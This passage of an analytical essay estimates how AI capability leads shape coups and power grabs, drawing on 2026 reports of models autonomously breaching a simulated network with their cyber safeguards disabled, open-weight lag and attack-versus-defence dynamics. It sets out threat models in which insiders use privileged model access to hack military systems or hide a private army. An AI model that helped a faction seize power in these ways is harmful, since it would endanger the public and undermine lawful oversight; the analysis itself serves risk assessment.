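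### What hacking tests suggest about *m*

Nobody has measured *m* for AI in a struggle between factions. The closest evidence comes from hacking. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had stronger security than earlier ones and, unlike them, no deliberately planted way in.

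In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

The jump from no successes to nothing but successes is better evidence of a minimum level of capability than of a very high *m*, because the models faced a fixed network rather than a rival that could respond. GPT-5.6 Sol was below the level this network required, and both Astra models were above it. GPT-6.2 Astra's advantage over GPT-6 Astra was in speed and cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

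The test had important limits. No security team was watching the network, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped detection, kept their access or done real damage. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started as if they were intruders who already had a foothold. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks.

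AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what a member of the public could do. This matters less for a coup by company insiders, who might be able to switch the safeguards off themselves. But the safeguards could deny this ability to an army that bought the public version.

AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. The perfect scores don't prove perfect reliability either. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

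The difference was more gradual in other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 per cent with Sol to 63 per cent with Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest, "elite" challenges.

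These figures allow a rough estimate of *m* in Tullock's formula, which gives the odds of winning as (*a*/*b*)ᵐ. GPT-6 Astra's odds of success were about 2.4 times GPT-5.6 Sol's on the medium challenges and about 10 times on the easy ones. If Astra is twice as strong as Sol, *m* is between 1.3 and 3.4. If it is four times as strong, both ends of that range are halved. The tests don't show how much stronger Astra is, and they involve software flaws rather than an opponent who fights back, so they are at best weak evidence that *m* is neither very small nor very large.

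Average scores can also hide sharp thresholds. A model that solves 39 per cent of hard challenges might solve the same 39 per cent every time and never solve the rest. A plotter who had to get into one particular network would then either have good enough AI or not. But if the plotter didn't know how hard the network was to break into, their estimated odds of success would rise gradually as the model improved.

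Long sequences of steps tend to make *m* higher. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in an easier simulated attack, against 16 for the next best model. Only Mythos Preview completed all 32, in three of its ten attempts. If every step had to work and each worked 95 per cent of the time, an attacker would succeed in 19 per cent of attempts. At 98 per cent per step, it would succeed in 52 per cent. Seizing power also takes many steps, so a small edge at each could greatly improve a faction's chance of success. The number of steps could also help active defenders, who might only have to stop one of them.

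### Attack and defence

Equal AI might still favour one side. Hirshleifer notes that the formula can give each side's resources a different weight. If AI made attackers twice as effective as defenders of the same strength, an attacker with equal AI would win 89 per cent of the time when *m* is 3, compared with 11 per cent if defenders had that advantage.

Officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) see a race between attack and defence. Dave Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, argued in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. But Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and attacks had not risen to match. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said in early November that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating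 system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. He said AI was helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were exploiting well-known weaknesses, often with cheap open models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Adequate AI is therefore enough against a badly maintained network, and an agency that neglects basic security gets little protection from having a better model than the intruder.

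Finding flaws also does little good if nobody installs the fixes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 analyzed Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. An army that took months to approve an update could be vulnerable to AI much weaker than its own.

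Weaker AI can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI's AI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic, Papadatos, thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A presidential guard with its own technicians could presumably adapt faster than a hospital but more slowly than a gang.

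If hacking favours attackers, that could help loyalists as well as plotters, because a loyal service could hack the plotters' drones. If attack were much easier than defence, each side might disable the other's automated systems. The outcome would then depend on who struck first and on equipment that hackers can't reach, such as helicopters with human crews. Plotters choose the moment, so they would probably gain more than loyalists, but they would also have to rely on people again.

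### How far apart the models are

The leading developers' models were close in capability in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on an index of general capability from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also tied on the index's cybersecurity version. Epoch AI had found earlier in the year that a gap of eight points corresponded to about four months, so Google's three-point gap is perhaps six weeks.

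The order also changes quickly. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 157 in early September. By 11 November, Anthropic had taken the lead with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra the following week.

All these scores are for models that outsiders can use. It is harder to know how far ahead the companies' internal models are, and release dates give only a minimum. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. AISI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra a week before OpenAI published its safety documentation. While Astra was still an "upcoming model", OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber risk. Insiders therefore knew about the ability, and may have been able to use it, before anyone outside could. The gap could be much longer than two weeks, and a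 company planning a coup would have reason to lengthen it.

Insiders and customers also face different restrictions. Only approved security users can use a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer cyber requests, and OpenAI monitors what they do with it. Two factions could therefore have the same model on the same day and still differ greatly in what they could do with it.

Factions that fall back on open-weight models are further behind. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A US agency that relied on open-weight models but refused to run Chinese ones would be nearly six months behind the public frontier, and further behind the labs if they had reached these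 scores earlier with private models.

Open-weight models may lag further behind closed models in hacking than they do in general. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 is about as good at hacking as closed models were six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

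A lead in months can be converted into a rough ratio of strengths. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). Length here means the time human experts would take. If strength doubles at that rate, a six-week lead makes a faction 1.25 times as strong as its rival, and a lead of six and a half months makes it 2.6 times as strong. With *m* between 1 and 3, the shorter lead gives the faction a 56 to 66 per cent chance of winning, and the longer lead gives it a 72 to 95 per cent chance.

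Doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete doesn't necessarily double a faction's strength, and the ratios leave out how many copies of a model each side can run. Newer models have also exceeded AISI's projection, and if AI research speeds up as Cotra expects, a month's lead will be worth more. Still, on these figures, having any leading model matters more than which one a faction has. An army using Gemini would be only slightly worse off than plotters using Claude, but an army that had lost access to every closed model might be in serious trouble.

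### Leads that need to last a night

Most coups are over in hours or days, and Musharraf's supporters in Pakistan needed only 17 hours. Even a brief lead in hacking, such as one that a rival would close in six weeks, could therefore last long enough. A lead in producing or exposing forged messages might matter only for the few hours in which officers were choosing sides, because by the time anyone proved that a broadcast was false, the officers who believed it could already have chosen a side.

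Speed can decide a contest this short even when both sides' AI is good enough. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both compromised Zero Energy in every run, but in 17 hours the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run would have finished, while the typical GPT-6 Astra run would have needed another day. Such a delay would probably hurt defenders more, because plotters can break into systems weeks beforehand, while a loyal service that needs to retake its drones may start only when the coup does. A service that had checked its systems in advance and had people watching them would be much less exposed.

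But plotters who prepare early give defenders time to undo their preparations. If a plan depended on three particular flaws, and each had a 20 per cent chance of being fixed in any month, the chance that all three were still open would be 51 per cent after one month and 13 per cent after three. Routine maintenance could ruin the plot even if nobody doing it knew the plot existed. Plotters with a lead in hacking therefore have a reason to act soon, or to keep a lead large enough to continue finding new flaws.

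Even if the lag stays constant, any one ability also stops being exclusive in time. If open-weight models remain six or seven months behind, one should be able to compromise a network like Zero Energy by about mid-2027, though AISI cautions that earlier gaps don't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and domestic rivals could use it the same way, because an agency that can see what the best closed models do today knows roughly what many more factions will be able to do next year.

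The winners also have to stay in power after the first night, which the plotters in Gabon in 1964 failed to do. A faction that won through better hacking would still face commanders with intact units, whose AI would soon be as good as the winner's. The faction's lead would have to last until it had replaced those commanders or taken control of their computers. That might take a week if the rivals all used one portal, and much longer if each service had its own data centre.

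### Leads that need to last for years

Building a private armed force takes far longer than hacking an existing one. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces took about twenty years to grow from militias into a force that could fight the army. A company with very advanced AI could presumably design weapons much faster, but it would still have to obtain materials, build factories and test the weapons.

Few developers could count on staying ahead for so long, because the top position can change within weeks. But a faction building its own force might not need to stay ahead once its AI could design and run an adequate one. A competitor's better model would not make the finished weapons any worse, and a few thousand working drones would still be dangerous to an army that had better software but no drones.

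Staying hidden is harder. Suppose rivals have a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering the project. It will probably stay hidden for one month, but its chance of staying hidden for three years is only 16 per cent. If the builder's AI is enough better than the investigators' to halve the monthly risk, that chance rises to 40 per cent. A lead would then matter mainly for concealment, and it would have to last all three years, because investigators who had better AI for even a single month might expose everything.

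If a company is caught with its army half built, the government could take over the factory. A president, by contrast, can build an automated guard openly, and rivals may watch it grow for years without any lawful reason to stop it.
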